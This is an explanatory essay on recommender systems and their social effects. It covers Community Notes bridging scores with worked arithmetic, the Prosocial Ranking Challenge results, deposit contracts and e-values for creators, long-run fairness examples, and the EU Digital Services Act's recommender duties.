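The same problem arises in social media. A user who asks for posts ridiculing a local teacher may enjoy the result, but the teacher has no say in it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Some users will choose feeds that are better for other people, such as less hostile ones, but third parties then depend on users' goodwill. Competition between outside providers doesn't remove this dependence, because a provider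 that makes its users' feeds slightly worse to protect other people may lose those users to one that doesn't.

### Notes that need support from both sides

Community Notes, which X (then Twitter) launched in 2021 as Birdwatch, gives people other than the recipient some say in what the recipient sees. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach called *bridging*.

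The system predicts the rating that person u will give note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful:

r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generous this rater tends to be. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint. As with the film vectors, the software works out these numbers from the data, using a method called *matrix factorisation*.

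According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main conditions for publishing a note are that its helpfulness i_n is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and 10 have −1. Suppose also that all are equally generous, so i_u is 0, and that μ is 0.3.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 90 | 1 | 0.75 |
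| Average rating from the 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Simple average | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Viewpoint, f_n | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness, i_n | 0.2 | 0.45 |

A simple average would favour note A because most raters share its viewpoint. The bridging rule attributes that support to the shared viewpoint and favours note B.

### Accuracy, speed and coverage

Published notes seem to be good. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and others in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62%. But X publishes only 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post, and Meta's version published 6%. Past notes typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a note halves the remaining sharing, it prevents only a tenth of the total. This may help explain why one study found that introducing Community Notes did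 little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

Part of the delay comes from the mathematics. To avoid publishing notes on thin evidence, the software pulls each helpfulness score towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness:

i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of real ratings and r̄ is the average rating left after removing the general level, generosity and viewpoint. Note B has an r̄ of 0.45, so it needs 72 ratings to reach 0.40. A note with an r̄ of 0.6 needs only 18.

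Many notes never get that many ratings. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main scoring model and found 529,847 notes that failed only on helpfulness. About a third would have passed with enough further ratings like those they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 69% received no more eligible ratings after three days, so waiting longer would not have helped most of them.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when it passes several safeguards and the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that for five notes X has already published. The measures include support, opposition and the number of raters on each side. Laprevotte applied the rule to the records of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. It would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. Randomly sampled users whom X asked to rate notes rated the added notes favourably 85.8%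 of the time, compared with 90.8% for the published notes.

The rule would also change who could manipulate the system. In Laprevotte's tests, it reduced the share of targeted notes that one hostile account could block from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raised the share that five cooperating accounts could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tests the existing algorithm in simulations where a minority of raters deliberately mark down helpful notes.

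Honest raters also have a reason to adjust their ratings. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that people who rate a note as helpful may get negative feedback if the system later classifies it as unhelpful. This discourages careless ratings, but it can also encourage raters to guess what others will say.

Agreement across one divide can also hide disagreement across another. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses a single viewpoint scale to avoid mistaking noise for patterns. A note that satisfies people at both ends of that scale could still misrepresent a small religious or regional group, whose objections would have little effect on the score.

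### Feeds ranked for social aims

Community Notes adds context to posts, but the same idea can rank a whole feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer. A browser extension changed their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

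One ranker promoted posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both parties would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum. The table compares all five together with the control group.

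| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties (index) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth towards own and other party, on a 100-point scale | −1.5 points |
| General trust in other people, on a 100-point scale | +1.7 points |
| Reported experience of using social media | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
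| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The gap in warmth shrank partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. The rankers had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy or support for political violence. The study tested ten main outcomes, which raises the chance that one result is a fluke, but the estimates for all five rankers showed less hostility. The estimates were statistically significant for only two rankers, the one that added news and the one that both promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage. The ranker closest to Community Notes, which was designed to find posts that both parties would value, had no significant effect on hostility and reduced time on X.

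The rise in time on X suggests that a platform doesn't always have to give up engagement to reduce hostility. But users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes, so a platform that used either would be asking its users to accept a small drawback for a social benefit.

Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because creators would adapt and users who became less hostile would share less hostile posts. Their experiment could not measure this because the participants were scattered among people with ordinary feeds. The study also leaves open who should choose the aims. In this experiment, a panel of academics and the research team chose them, but a platform's owners could choose very different ones.

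### Contracts that use private knowledge

Ratings show what users think of finished work, but creators may know more about what they are about to release. Jordan proposes incentives that lead people to act on such knowledge. The designer offers a menu of contracts with different costs, risks and rewards, and each participant picks one using information that the designer doesn't have.

Jordan suggests a kind of menu for a buyer who cannot judge sellers' products. The same kind of menu could help a recommender decide which new videos to try. Suppose a creator can pay a deposit of 10 to enter a series in a trial, where the platform shows it to a test audience. If the response is good enough, the creator receives promotion worth 200. A bad series passes the trial 5% of the time and a good one 80% of the time.

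- Bad series: 0.05 × 200 − 10 = 0
- Good series: 0.80 × 200 − 10 = 150

Creators have a strong reason to enter a good series and nothing to gain by entering one they know is bad. The platform can therefore devote less of its exploration to bad videos without knowing in advance which ones they are.

For a bad series, the reward divided by the deposit is 20 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. Statisticians use the term *e-value* for a quantity that averages at most 1 when a product is bad. Jordan cites a 2024 proof by Bates and colleagues that contracts for this kind of test give sellers the right incentives exactly when the contracts' payoffs can take the form of e-values.

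The contract depends on the platform knowing how often bad work passes. If the true rate is 10%, a bad series earns an average profit of 10, and the trial will attract more bad series. The trial also selects only for what its test measures, so one based on clicks would reward misleading titles. The deposit also excludes talented creators who cannot afford it.

Jordan also describes a music market that links musicians, listeners and brands. A recommender suggests a song to a brand, the brand pays the musician when it uses the song, and other brands can see how audiences react. United Masters, where Jordan is a board member, uses this design and has signed more than 1.5 million musicians. That figure shows that the company can attract musicians, but it doesn't show whether they earn more than they would elsewhere or whether listeners are better off.

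### Unequal wallets and missing prices

Jordan measures social welfare as the difference between what people are willing to pay and what they actually pay, added up across everyone. But willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. In the earlier restaurant example, Tom gains 0.6 from getting the last seat at A instead of going to B, while Maya gains only 0.1. Suppose Maya is rich and would pay £200 for each unit of value, while Tom would pay £20. Maya offers up to £20 for the seat and Tom up to £12, so Maya gets it. The total value falls from 1.7 to 1.2, even though the market allocated the seat correctly by Jordan's measure. Giving everyone an equal budget of tokens would reduce this problem, but someone would have to decide who gets tokens and what the tokens can buy.

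Other effects have no price. Nobody buys or sells a change in a friend's opinion, and when a navigation app sends drivers down a quiet street, the residents are not part of the transaction. A regulator can charge for some harms, as cities do with congestion charges, but it has to measure them first.

Jordan discusses a similar gap in markets for data. A user may accept some loss of privacy in return for a service, but gets nothing more when the platform sells the data to other companies. Jordan suggests platforms could promise to add a set amount of noise to the data before selling it. Users would prefer platforms that add more noise, buyers would pay less for noisier data, and the outcome would depend on both. This could protect users who understand the choice and have other platforms to go to, but not people described by someone else's data.

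### Fairness as a long-run goal

A planner can also count the later effects of today's recommendations. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness can raise engagement over time by keeping users and creators on the platform. Their example has two groups of 100 users and one of 10, and specifies how much a user in each group values each creator.

| | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
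| Group 1 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (100 users) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 (10 users) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Creators tend to leave if they get less than 10% of the exposure. De Pasquale and colleagues make leaving a matter of chance, but this example uses a strict cut-off of 21 viewers to simplify the arithmetic. The next table compares two kinds of fairness with simply giving each user the best match. *Equal exposure* guarantees every creator 21 viewers. *Equal opportunity* sets each creator's minimum in proportion to how much users would value that creator's work, here at a level that gives creator 2 exactly 21 viewers.

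| Rule | Total value, first round | Total value, later rounds | Creators who stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match for each user | 189.0 | 182.0 | 1 |
| Equal exposure | 164.6 | 164.6 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Equal opportunity | 183.2 | 183.5 | 1 and 2 |

Equal opportunity moves 11 users in group 2 to creator 2, and each of them loses 0.5. In later rounds this saves each of the 10 users in group 3 from losing 0.7. Equal exposure also keeps creator 2 but sends another 21 users to creator 3, whom almost nobody wants. The long-run gain therefore depends on the definition of fairness. Under equal opportunity it is only 1.5 per round, after a loss of 5.8 in the first round. De Pasquale and colleagues add that creator 3 might still be worth keeping, either because it is the only source of some viewpoint or because creators improve with support.

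Users can also leave. In another of their examples, a platform starts with 495 users in one group and 505 in another. Each round, it finds something to recommend to 40% of the first group and 50% of the second, and the rest leave. Newcomers resemble the users already there. After one round the first group has about 470 members, and it keeps shrinking. A planner that optimises only current engagement would favour the second group even more, but one that plans further ahead may give the first group more exposure now to keep its members.

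### Meeting a target without forcing it every minute

Fairness over time is less costly than fairness in every list. A news platform that wants to give sports stories a certain amount of exposure can provide most of it at weekends, when more sports fans visit. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple *proportional controller* that works a little like a thermostat:

adjusted score = original score + γ × shortfall

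The shortfall is how far a group of items is behind its target to date, or 0 if it is on track. γ sets how strongly the system responds. Suppose sports stories should get 300 views over ten days. After five days they should have 150, but they have 120. With γ at 0.01, each sports story gets a boost of 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 until the group catches up. The software can still rank each user's items separately, so the method is fast enough for a live feed.

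The controller can only meet a target it is given. To choose a good one, a planner needs to know how today's exposure affects who stays, what creators make and what users come to like. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that few validated models of these responses exist and that the long-term data needed to build them are hard to get. They also cite research on hiring, lending and education in which fairness rules helped, harmed or made no difference to the groups they were meant to protect, depending on how people responded. Their own results come from deliberately simple simulations, which make a good case for testing long-run fairness but do not justify assuming that its benefits will offset any losses.

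### The Digital Services Act

In each of these designs, the platform can still choose the objective or the rules. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts some outside pressure on that choice. Trattner explains that Article 27 requires platforms to disclose the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them, and that Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling (automated analysis of a person's data).

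These duties help recipients, so they have the same limit as other forms of user control. A person who turns profiling off still lives among people who leave it on. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X also suggests that switching to a chronological feed may not undo a ranked feed's effects, because users keep following the same accounts. Neither article requires a full reset, although the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend a permanent one. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess compliance.

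Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess *systemic risks* every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These include risks to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public health and children, and the assessment must consider the design of recommenders. The duties therefore cover harm to people who never saw a recommendation. However, each platform writes its own assessment. If it relies on ordinary A/B tests, it can miss harms that spread between users, and outside auditors may miss them too unless they can test the system themselves.

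Early enforcement of the DSA mostly concerned matters other than recommenders. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to a profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling. In December, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. The Commission addressed recommenders more directly in 2026. In January it extended an investigation of X to cover the risks from its recommender, and in February it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its personalised recommendations, broke the DSA's rules.
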